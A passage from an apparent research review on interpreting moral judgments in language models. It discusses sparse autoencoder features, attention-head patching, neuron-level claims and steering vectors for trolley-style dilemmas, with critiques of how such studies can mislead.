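A label based on activating texts describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what it does. This is because the vector **e**ᵢ determines which hidden states activate the feature, while **d**ᵢ determines what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore examines the two separately, and tests a feature by subtracting only *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ from the hidden state.

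This test covered features whose directions point clearly towards a group of related output words, such as "cold" and "frozen". Removing one of these features changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model and layer. Removing a control feature of matched size changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met the criterion for pointing towards such a group. The effect of removing the rest is harder to predict, and a tidy label may make it seem more predictable than it is.

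Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a case where a label was wrong about the effect. They studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that was active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings, and so had the label "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added the feature's direction at several strengths. (Hidden states at that layer had an average length of about 1,577.)

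| Strength added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the disclaimer rate fell and the model began to write about being "deep in contemplation and introspection", which suggests that the feature does not simply produce disclaimers. Much of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of 96 replies passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Subtracting a feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, because the replies remained about as varied as before. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of replies. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, a change that could not have been predicted from the feature's label.

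We don't know how common such surprises are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but the strengths that changed the text's style also made it repetitive. They also warn that common checks for broken output look only for loops and very short replies. Some sets of replies passed these checks even though their vocabulary was only a third as varied as usual.

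Testing features one at a time can also miss their joint effect. The researchers took three features in Qwen that all seemed to concern philosophy of mind and subtracted them while the model wrote a recipe, explained a car engine or answered an open question. At moderate strength, removing any one of them left the practical answers intact, but removing all three replaced content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies. Subtracting random directions that distorted the hidden states by a similar amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 replies, and removing five other sets of three features never did. In Llama 3.1 8B the joint effect was less distinct, because subtracting a single feature with matched force did about as much damage. If a "dilemma" feature were removed, other features could compensate for it in the same way.

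An informal experiment with Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B found a similar mismatch between features' labels and their effects on moral judgments. The experimenters strengthened or weakened features labeled with concepts such as fairness and empathy while the models rated statements about moral questions, such as whether harming one person is acceptable if it helps many. One "fairness" feature could shift the ratings while another barely changed them. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than Llama 3.1, especially on statements about harming some people to help others.

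This resistance partly depended on wording. When the experimenters rewrote the statements to favor letting many people suffer over harming one, and reversed the scoring to match, Llama 3.3 seemed much more willing to accept harm and was easier to steer. But a model that tended to disagree with any statement about harm would also score as more willing to accept it after the reversal. This is the same problem as the bias towards "no" that Huang measured. Features that shift such ratings may be changing the model's tendency to agree rather than its judgment about sacrifice.

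### Features labeled "trolley" and "dilemma"

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features from many autoencoders, has several entries that look relevant. The labels come from language models.

| Entry | Model and layer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 109341 | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned, layer 11 | The word "trolley"; also "moving towards" |
| Neuronpedia 26550 | Llama 3.1 8B, base, layer 15 | Difficult choices and ethical dilemmas |
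| Neuronpedia 11388 | Llama 3.1 8B, base, layer 20 | Moral and ethical dilemmas |
| Neuronpedia 54256 | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned, layer 25 | Moral and ethical dilemmas |

The "trolley" feature comes from one of the collections that Yu and colleagues used. It is active on about one token in 20,000, which is plausible for a rare word. If the longer label is right, the feature should respond to a tram timetable or a shopping trolley as well as to the lever case. A different language model produced the other label, "moving towards", so this apparently simple feature has no agreed description.

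The feature in layer 15 is the best candidate for a dilemma detector, because three language models independently described it in terms of hard choices. One description included being torn between two options, which fits any dilemma, moral or not.

The evidence for the other two features is weaker. The layer 20 feature is active on about one token in 300, which seems too often for a feature that responds only to moral dilemmas in ordinary web text. The words it promotes most include "personally", "I", "balance" and "Should", so it may respond to people giving opinions or advice. The words that the layer 25 feature promotes have no obvious connection with dilemmas. Another feature in Neuronpedia has one label about political positions and another about life-and-death ethical dilemmas. It is active on more than 3% of tokens, far too many for a feature that responds only to such dilemmas.

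Anthropic describes a feature for "inner conflict" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features with the most similar directions concern relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Claude 3 Sonnet seems to group different kinds of conflict together, but this does not show that it uses any of these features to reach a moral verdict.

No one seems to have documented a feature for the trolley problem with both activating texts and a causal test. One may still exist under a vague label, or in an autoencoder that nobody has searched for it. The features for Llama 3.1 8B are public, so researchers could easily start by running them on the floodwater and dead-people prompts. They would also have to vary the phrasing, because a supposedly moral feature may depend on a cue word such as "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language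 Models* tests this possibility by exchanging the wording around moral and neutral content.

### Features compared with simple probes

A sparse autoencoder may offer little advantage for a concept that researchers can already label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summarize three comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on features did no better than ordinary probes. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines were better at steering than features. SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, reported that improvements on the usual technical measures did not lead to better practical performance.

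Yu and colleagues found that features usually had more effect than the foundation vectors, which seems to contradict the second finding. The way they selected features may explain the difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite work by Arad and colleagues, who found that the features that respond most to a concept in the input are rarely those that most affect the output. Yu and colleagues chose features by the direction each one adds, which may have favored features with an effect. However, they needed the foundation vectors to make this selection, and those required labeled scenes, so their features refined the simpler method but did not replace it.

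A trolley study would therefore do better to start with a probe or a difference of means, derived from minimal pairs, and use an autoencoder to check the result. If the supposed dilemma direction most resembled features for trains, violent death or classroom exercises, the researchers would know which confounds to remove from their prompts.

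## Tracing the attention heads that produce a verdict

Minimal pairs can also help researchers find the parts of a network that produce a verdict. Attention heads are a natural place to look because only they carry information between tokens, so anything the earlier words of a trolley prompt contribute to the answer must pass through some of them to reach the last token. Researchers can test the heads one at a time with activation patching, which some call causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In November 2026, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini used it on 14 models for *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They found that the heads that affect a model's moral answers matter about as much for its answers about manners, prudence and taste.

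### Copying one head's output

One of the pairs in the November study is "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking". The model's judgment of each version is a score *S*, the total probability of 14 positive next words (such as "acceptable" and "right") minus that of 14 negative ones (such as "unacceptable" and "wrong"). The researchers run the better version and save every head's output. They then run the worse version with the output of a single head *h* replaced by its saved output, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The effect of that head on pair *i* is

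*e*ᵢₕ = *S*ᵢ(worse version, *h* copied from the better one) − *S*ᵢ(worse version).

They repeat this for every head and convert the effects into shares:

shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / Σₖ |*e*ᵢₖ|,

where the sum runs over all the heads in the model.

In an example with invented numbers, the comforting version scores 0.50 and the mocking version −0.40, a gap of 0.90. Copying only head A raises the mocking version's score to −0.28, an effect of 0.12. Copying only head B lowers it to −0.44, an effect of −0.04, and copying only head C raises it to −0.36, an effect of 0.04. If the model had only these heads, their shares of the total absolute effect would be 60%, 20% and 20%.

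A head's share shows how it compares with other heads, not what fraction of the verdict it produces. Head A has a share of 60% but closes only 13% of the gap. In real models, the effects of single heads don't add up to the gap either. On an early set of moral pairs, the absolute effects of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B summed to 3.5 on average, about nine times the average gap of 0.39.

For a question with two fixed answers, researchers can instead measure the difference between the two answers' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. On a trolley prompt, the measure would be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no".

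The results also depend on how the two inputs differ. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the heads of GPT-2 on sentences such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The heads found by replacing a token with another were mostly different from those found by adding random noise to it. The heads found by replacement agreed better with earlier, more detailed work.

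The two versions should also have the same number of tokens, or the copied outputs are inserted at the wrong words. In Liga, Yu and Magnini's early set, about a third of the pairs had mismatched lengths, and this alone made the models' pathways seem to fall into two types. The lever and footbridge prompts differ in many words and usually in length, so they would make a poor pair for patching.

### Moral, normative and descriptive pairs

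A head that moves the answer to "Mocking a crying child is morally" might respond to moral content. It might also respond to any judgment of someone's conduct, including judgments about rudeness or carelessness, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini needed pairs that would separate these possibilities, so they wrote phrases of the following kinds:

| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
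|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
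| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs are normative but not moral. They use the same sentence patterns as the moral pairs, and the two versions in every pair differ by only one to three tokens.

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which kind each pair was supposed to be. A pair stayed in the study if at least four annotators picked the intended version as better and at least four saw the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none). That left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs a mean moral rating of 2.8 and the other normative pairs a mean of 0.2.

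Each phrase appeared in two main prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". Both began with two fixed sentences, which called a sunny day good and a flat tire bad. Without these, a model would rarely continue "is" with a word of praise or blame.

The researchers tested seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. In an earlier search, they had chosen ten heads in each model whose effects were larger on moral pairs than on neutral ones. They fixed the choice of heads, their hypotheses and how they would interpret each possible result before running any model on the new pairs.

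### The same heads for every kind of norm

If the ten heads were specialized for morality, they would have a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on the other normative pairs. The researchers divided one share by the other for each of the 14 models and took the geometric mean. The mean ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). They had decided beforehand that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would be too close to 1 to call the heads specifically moral.

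The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. However, their share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, which at first suggests that they specialize in judging conduct.

To test this, the researchers wrote more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the normative pairs, so the difference was between phrases about people and phrases about things. With "morally" in the prompt, about half of the difference remained between phrases about conduct and phrases about good or bad luck. The researchers call the heads a "general evaluation circuit", which fits these results better than a moral or even a purely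 normative circuit.

Patching shows that a head's output can shift an answer, but not that the head is necessary for it. To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of all ten heads with their averages over many prompts, which removes anything specific to one phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, this reduced the gap by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs. Removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%.

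They then repeated the test with other prompts. The table gives the median percentage of the gap that disappeared, with the figure for random heads in parentheses. These rows use log-odds or the scores of the answer labels, so they aren't exactly comparable with the figures above.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other normative pairs | Models in which the ten heads beat all 20 random sets on moral pairs |
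|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase and "is" | 24% (3%) | 22% (3%) | 13 of 14 |
| The phrase and "is socially" | 37% (4%) | 35% (3%) | 14 of 14 |
| A question asking whether it is good or bad | 30% (3%) | 35% (4%) | 11 of 14 |
| A choice between the two versions, labeled A and B | 24% (5%) | 21% (7%) | 6 of 14 |
| The same options, but asking which contains a given word | 7% (5%) | 6% (6%) | 3 of 14 |

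The heads also affect the scores of sentences from outside the study. The researchers used 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labeled acceptable and half unacceptable, such as "I smothered the crying baby in my arms". Removing the ten heads eliminated a median of 37% to 39% of the difference between the two groups' average scores, depending on the prompt. Removing random heads eliminated 1% to 3%.

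Removing the ten heads changed the scores a lot but their order much less. With "morally" in the prompt, a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one 90% of the time before the removal and 86% of the time after it. The scores still mostly separated the two groups, so the ten heads are only part of the mechanism. All 400 scenarios are about morality, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to moral judgments.

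The heads seem to affect the verdict mostly through later parts of the network, since their direct contribution to the gap in the final answer scores was only about 2%. At the last token, they put a median of 28% of their attention on the words "is morally", compared with 15% for the average head. They also gave extra weight to the words that differ between the two versions.

The researchers patched the whole hidden state of the last token, one layer at a time, to see when the verdict reaches it. Half of the gap was present about halfway through the network without the word "morally", and about two-thirds of the way through with it. The depth was nearly the same for moral and other normative pairs.

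Instruction tuning left most of this pattern in place. In six of the seven model pairs, the heads' shares in the base model and in the tuned version correlated at 0.88 to 0.96. But the base model's most important head remained among the top ten in only four of the seven tuned versions. Researchers studying a tuned version could therefore reasonably start with the list of heads from its base model, but they would have to test each head again.

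### Three errors that make a component look moral

The early search seemed to find far more specialization. Liga, Yu and Magnini attribute the difference to three methodological errors, which could occur just as easily in a trolley study.

Comparing a head's raw effects on different sets of prompts can mislead, because heads in general may have larger effects on one set. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral controls, such as pairs about the weather in Paris in summer and winter. But the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs, so a head with twice the effect was not unusual. If a head's effect is 0.20 on a moral pair and 0.10 on a control pair, and the totals for all heads are 4 and 2, its share of the total is 5% in both cases. The model's top head had a raw effect 4.64 times as large on moral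 pairs, but its share was only 2.41 times as large.

Control prompts that differ in wording from the moral prompts also exaggerate specialization. The neutral controls ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own answer words, while every moral pair ended in "is morally". When the researchers used normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" as controls for Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio fell from 2.25 to 1.03. Most of the apparent moral effect had come from another difference between the two sets, either the wording, the answer words or the controls being descriptive.

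The other error is to test components on the same pairs used to select them, which favors heads that scored highly by chance. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top head's share on the early moral pairs was 2.43 times its share on normative pairs with the same ending. On the new pairs, the corresponding ratio for the top heads of all 14 models was only 1.12 with "morally" and 0.95 without it.

Even testing on new pairs doesn't fully solve this problem, because any two categories of prompt will divide the effect among the heads a little differently. The researchers therefore selected heads on each category in turn. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a share of the effect 1.04 times as large on the other moral pairs as on normative pairs. For heads chosen on normative pairs, the share was 1.01 times as large on normative pairs as on moral pairs. These ratios are so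 close that there is no extra effect specific to moral pairs to explain.

A large patching effect can also come from something much simpler than a judgment. Copying the output of the first feed-forward block at every token recovered 70% to 80% of the gap in every model, for every kind of pair. This block carries the identity of the changed word, so copying it amounts to changing "mocking" back to "comforting". Patching between a prompt about pulling a lever and one about pushing a man could likewise identify the components that distinguish "pull" from "push".

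### Earlier claims of moral neurons

Some researchers have made stronger claims about single neurons. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits*, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) concluded that their results support the existence of "discrete sub-circuits that influence moral outputs". According to their online summary, *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, they paired moral statements with immoral ones for each of six moral foundations. One pair, for example, contrasted the statement that one should help a stranger in distress with the statement that it is fine to ignore the stranger's suffering. They called a neuron moral if it was more active on the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of the pairs and the difference in activation was more than about 0.005.

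Many neurons could pass this test by chance in a model with hundreds of thousands of them. With 20 pairs, for example, a neuron with no real preference would favor the moral statement in at least 12 about a quarter of the time. Comparing moral with immoral statements also can't separate morality from pleasantness or from other kinds of praise and blame. The only other controls were morally neutral statements.

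Schacht and Lanquillon then set the selected neurons to zero while the models wrote replies, and measured the effect with a probe trained to distinguish moral text from neutral text. When they zeroed the neurons for care, some models' replies became less empathetic and more neutral. This is evidence that the neurons affect how a reply sounds, but a reply can lose its empathetic tone without changing its verdict. Removing neurons could also damage the writing in general. For example, some neurons linked to sanctity overlapped with those for punctuation and sentence structure, and strong interventions on them made the text less coherent.

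Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance*, tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on 284 pairs such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". In each of two late layers, they picked the five neurons whose activation at the last token differed most between the two versions, then raised or lowered those activations. They reported that this "flipped" the model's stance on all 284 pairs, and that changing the activations in the opposite direction reversed the effect. With one neuron per layer, 89.1% of the pairs flipped.

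The criterion for a "flip" appears to have been much weaker than a change of answer from "wrong" to "acceptable". At the neuron level, the threshold for success was a shift of 0.039 in the difference between the permissive and restrictive answers' scores, which multiplies the odds of a permissive answer by only about 1.04. The model also already leaned towards the permissive answer on 253 of the 284 pairs, so pushing it further that way could not have reversed its answer on those pairs.

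The test also partly built in the expected direction. Liga and Yu first gave each neuron a small trial push, and reversed the push if the answer moved the wrong way. As they acknowledge, they also chose the strength of the push using the same pairs on which they reported results. Their controls were neutral sentences about subjects such as weather and geography. The experiment therefore shows that a few neurons can nudge a moral answer, but not that those neurons deal with morality.

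In a stricter test for the November study, the researchers selected the 25 neurons in each layer that best separated moral from other normative pairs on half of the data, then replaced their activity with its average on the other half. Without the word "morally", the moral gap shrank by 5% to 9% in four Llama models, while the other gaps hardly changed. The remaining ten models showed no reduction specific to moral pairs.

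Even the effect in those four models may have more to do with subject matter than with morality. The researchers wrote matched pairs about the same situation, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, which is mainly a moral matter, or without fastening your own, which is mainly a prudential one. Removing the neurons in Llama 3.2 1B reduced the gap by 5.9% for the moral pairs and 5.4% for the prudential ones. In the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the reduction was only one or two points larger for the moral pairs.

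### Recognizing that a matter is moral

The models can tell the standards apart even though the standards share heads. When Liga, Yu and Magnini ended the prompt with "is a matter of" and gave five worked examples, the most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of prompts, depending on the model. Guessing would give 20%. Without the examples, accuracy was between 54% and 76%.

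The information is also present when the prompt asks only whether something is good or bad. For these prompts, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a hidden state is likely to lead to, and found that it could separate moral pairs from other normative pairs. They fitted the lens for the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters and also used it to find a direction that separates moral words from words for the other standards. In seven of the eight models, removing or exchanging this direction weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and verdicts on the other pairs by less or not at all.

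The intervention affected moral verdicts more than others, even though the researchers had not derived the direction from the test pairs. This result is therefore better evidence than the neuron results. Still, most of the verdict remained, so detecting that a matter is moral seems to contribute only a little to classifying it as right or wrong.

The ten heads carry this information too, but so do other heads. A linear classifier identified the standard from what the ten heads add to the hidden state with a median accuracy of 83%, and it did equally well with ten random heads. Without that comparison, a researcher might have taken the 83% as a sign that the ten heads specialize in telling moral matters from others.

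The results from the study's sparse autoencoders looked different at first. Each of the 14 autoencoders, which covered seven of the models, had between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. The researchers then swapped the last words of the prompts in Llama 3.2 1B. The features' mean activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "morally" became "typically", and their mean activation on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally".

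The new pairs confirmed that these features mostly detect the cue word. The features were nearly as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a moral phrase. Across the autoencoders, activation on descriptive pairs was 70% to 99% of that on moral pairs when both ended in "morally". Without the word, activation on moral pairs dropped to 1% to 33% of its usual level. When "Morally speaking" started the sentence instead, the features were hardly more active than with no cue, so they respond mainly to a moral word at the token where the researchers measure them.

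A smaller group of features may reflect moral content. The researchers selected features that separated moral from other normative pairs on half of the data, then removed them on the other half. Without the cue word, removing them reduced the moral gap by 5% to 10% in 4 of 10 autoencoders, and the other gaps by less. Many of these features were for words such as "stealing" and "torture" or for ordinary function words, so it is unclear whether they represent anything more abstract than moral vocabulary.

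A failure to find moral features would also be weak evidence that a model has none. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reproduced the difference between the two versions of a pair with more error than predicting no difference would have given. They described each prompt as a whole reasonably well, but lost most of what decides between "right" and "wrong".

### From single acts to a choice between two harms

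These results make it less likely that a trolley verdict comes from a dedicated moral module. The model may well use the same heads to judge a rude guest or a badly packed tent. However, every phrase in the study describes one act or situation, and one version of each pair is clearly better. A model could often get such pairs right by responding to the difference between words like "comforting" and "mocking". Doing so would help little in the lever case, where both options are bad and the model has to compare five deaths with one.

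The test in which models chose between options A and B comes closest to a trolley question. Removing the ten heads weakened the choice by a median of 24% on moral pairs, but it did more damage than every random set in only six of the 14 models. In three of those six, it also did more damage than every random set when the question was which option contained a given word. In two of these three, removing the heads eliminated both kinds of answer, so the damage was not specific to evaluation. The heads' role is therefore much less certain for choices than for words such as "right" and "wrong". Llama 3.1 8B is one of the more promising models for a trolley experiment, since removing the heads reduced the gap by 44% in the moral choice and by 15% in the word-finding control.

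The comparison between kinds of norm also doesn't show how a model handles a conflict between moral theories. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci look for points inside transformer blocks where the pathways for different ethical frameworks first come together and then separate. They report that blocking the branches for other frameworks increases reasoning in the targeted one. This is compatible with a general evaluation circuit, because a model could use the same heads for ethics and etiquette and still have partly separate routes for utilitarian and deontological reasons. Only the separation between utilitarian and deontological routes would help explain why a model approves of pulling the lever but not of pushing a person onto the track.

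Researchers could apply head patching to the lever case using the minimal pair in which the five people are either "still alive" or "already dead". They could then repeat the test on a prudential case with the same structure, in which frost will reach five of your tomato plants, either still alive or already dead, unless you move a cover onto them and expose one healthy plant. If the heads that change the lever verdict accounted for the same share of the effect in both cases, they would probably be comparing losses of any kind. If their share were larger in the lever case, researchers could use the floodwater version to help find out why. Heads that respond to human deaths should have an equally large share there, while heads that help the model recall the famous puzzle should have a smaller one.

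## Changing the verdict by adding a direction

Head patching copies everything a component contributes, including any parts that nobody has interpreted. Steering is more selective, because researchers add a single direction that they have chosen and named. If a direction represents saving the most lives, adding it to the hidden states of a footbridge prompt should make the model more likely to choose pushing. Researchers steered moral answers this way in several 2026 studies, but they disagree about whether the directions represent what they are named for.

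### The direction, the layer and the strength

While the model runs, researchers replace the hidden state **h** after a chosen layer by

**h** ← **h** + α**v**,

where **v** is the direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A negative strength subtracts the direction. Some researchers change only the last token of the prompt, which can be enough to move a one-word verdict. Others also change every token the model writes, so that the direction can affect its reasons.

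The direction usually comes from a difference of means or a logistic probe. Researchers often pick the layer where the two kinds of prompt are easiest to tell apart, but steering there may have little effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) found that one of its directions was slightly easier to read in a deep layer, but steering there was ineffective, so it used a middle layer.

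The effect of a given α depends on the length of the hidden states, which varies widely between models. An α of 60 is a modest change to a hidden state of length 430 but would overwhelm one of length 50. Yu and colleagues therefore stated α as a fraction of the usual hidden-state length when they steered with moral-foundation vectors and sparse features.

For a small strength α, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" changes by roughly α(**g**·**v**), where **g** lists how fast this difference rises with each number in the hidden state. Suppose "no" leads by 1 point, so that "yes" has a probability of 27%. If **g**·**v** is 0.5, a strength of 4 adds 2 points and raises "yes" to 73%. A vector named "save the most lives" could have this effect because it represents that idea, because it partly points towards the word "yes", or because it makes the model more likely to endorse any action.

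The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. If the named vector has a larger effect, it does more than disturb the network, but the comparison can't show which part of the vector was responsible.

### Rules, consequences and ten conflict pairs

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) built a direction for how a moral question is framed. Rule-framed questions ask whether an action is acceptable given a stated norm. Consequence-framed questions ask whether it is acceptable given the outcomes for those involved. In each group, the benchmark's answer was "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half.

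Shi trained two logistic probes on 720 examples, one to tell the framings apart and one to tell the benchmark's answers apart. The probes worked on rescaled hidden states, so Shi divided each weight by that number's standard deviation to get back to the original scale, then scaled the result to length 1. For steering Qwen2.5 7B, Shi chose layer 10 of 28, where the ratio

*J* = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

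was highest. Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two groups' average positions along the direction, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances.

Positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and only 0.03 with the benchmark's answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave similar results. This shows that the model represents the framing separately from the correct answer. But Qwen gave the correct answer only 61% of the time, so these correlations don't rule out that adding the framing direction also changes how readily the model says "acceptable".

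The main test used ten pairs of new questions in which the two framings have opposite answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare drug for two patients, a child of 10 and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. In the rule-framed question, the dose must go to whoever came first, so treating the older patient is acceptable. In the consequence-framed question, treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, so treating the older patient is unacceptable.

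Shi added the framing direction at a strength of 60, about 14% of the usual length of the hidden state. The model then answered seven of the ten rule-framed questions correctly, up from four. It changed none of its answers to the consequence-framed questions, eight of which were correct, although the odds of "acceptable" rose about 14-fold on average. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have flipped answers in both groups.

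Ten questions per group are too few to establish this. Shi's 95% confidence interval for the steered accuracy on rule-framed questions is 35% to 91%, which includes the original 40%. If three flips were distributed at random among the 20 questions, all three would fall in the rule-framed group about one time in ten.

There is also a ceiling effect, which Shi acknowledges. Adding the direction flips an answer only if it moves the log-odds of "acceptable" past zero, where "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are equally likely. Suppose the log-odds are −1 on a rule-framed question and −4 on a consequence-framed one. Raising both by 2.6 gives +1.6 and −1.4, so only the first answer flips, even though the direction had the same effect on both. If the other pairs have the same answers as the doctor pair, the model had already answered "acceptable" on the two consequence-framed questions it got wrong,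 so those couldn't flip to "acceptable" either.

Shi's benchmark results fit a general push toward "acceptable" better. On rule-framed questions, adding the direction raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.03 when that was the right answer and by 2.88 when it was wrong. A direction that made the model follow the stated rule should have lowered those log-odds when the rule forbids the act. The largest gain in accuracy, from 18% to 32%, was on consequence-framed questions whose right answer is "acceptable", and a general push would also improve accuracy there.

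The signs are inconsistent, however. In a comparison of layers, the same strength at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.08 on rule-framed questions whose answer is "acceptable", instead of raising them by 2.03. Shi also describes the positive strength as a move towards consequences in one passage but links it to rule framing in another. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out which way the direction points.

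Adding the direction at a strength of 40 moved the log-odds by 1.72 on average, more than twice as much as either of two random directions (0.78 and 0.64). But the direction may partly represent wording. On 32 newly written questions, including the conflict pairs, the framing probe was right 59% of the time, and random guessing would do at least as well nearly one time in five. A keyword search was right 75% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that their framework probes similarly depended on benchmark templates. Removing the direction had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to need it. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, not that they reason by rules or consequences.

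### Testing a vector against its competitor

A vector built in the same way as the steering vector, but for the opposite purpose, is a better control than a random vector. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, call this the competing-target test. They applied it to utilitarianism and to Kantian deontology, in which the test of an act is whether everyone could follow the rule the person is acting on. They used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B.

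To build the vectors, Xu and Sun gave each model the same dilemmas with different instructions. A neutral instruction asked for a decision and brief reasons. A framework instruction defined Kantian or utilitarian ethics and asked for a decision and brief reasons under that theory. Each theory's vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states under that theory's instruction and under the neutral one, taken at the last token after layer 20 of 32. They also tried principal component analysis and a logistic classifier, which gave almost the same directions.

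They added each vector at the last prompt token and at every token of the reply. Another language model then scored each reply for applying each of the two frameworks, with no credit for merely naming one. Each score is the sum of three marks of 0, 1 or 2, divided by six.

If *Y*_K(**v**_U) is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the pair's specificity is

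Spec = ½{[*Y*_K(**v**_K) − *Y*_K(**v**_U)] + [*Y*_U(**v**_U) − *Y*_U(**v**_K)]}.

In an invented example, both scores start at 0.50. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.65. The utilitarian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.68 and the utilitarian score to 0.67. The specificity is ½(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.18, so looking only at the Kantian vector's effect on that score would make it seem more successful than it is.

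Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half a mark on the six-mark scale. They classed a result as below this margin only if the upper end of its confidence range was below it. Meeting this test is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which could happen because a study is small.

They first tested eight situations that were not used to build the vectors, with three ways of building them and two strengths. All six combinations were below the margin in every model. They then repeated one combination, the average-difference vectors at the higher strength, on 24 more situations. The table gives the results for all 32 situations. For the instructions, it shows selectivity, which is how much more an instruction raises its own framework's score than the competing framework's.

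| Model | Selectivity of instructions (name only / with definition) | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound | Identical replies under both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered reply scored 0.83 for both frameworks. When the prompt asked for Kantian ethics, the Kantian score rose to 1.00 and the other fell to 0.00, a selectivity of (1.00 − 0.83) − (0.00 − 0.83) = 1.00. Under either vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, and the replies differed mainly in their last few phrases. The decision in every reply was to follow school policy.

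The vectors were weak in some models. The higher strength was 20% of the hidden state's length in Llama but only 5% in Qwen, and about two-thirds of Qwen's identical replies on the first eight situations also matched its unsteered reply. Qwen's result at this strength may therefore show only that the vectors did little. Xu and Sun also tried larger strengths, which gave a few exceptions but did not cleanly separate the frameworks.

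Their scores depend on a language model's judgment. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, put every result it checked in the same class as the first model did, but the two models' Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34. The identical replies don't have this problem, since any consistent judge would give them the same score.

### Splitting the vectors into shared and specific parts

The two vectors have such similar effects because they point in similar directions. Any two vectors can be written as

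**v**_K = **s** + **d** and **v**_U = **s** − **d**,

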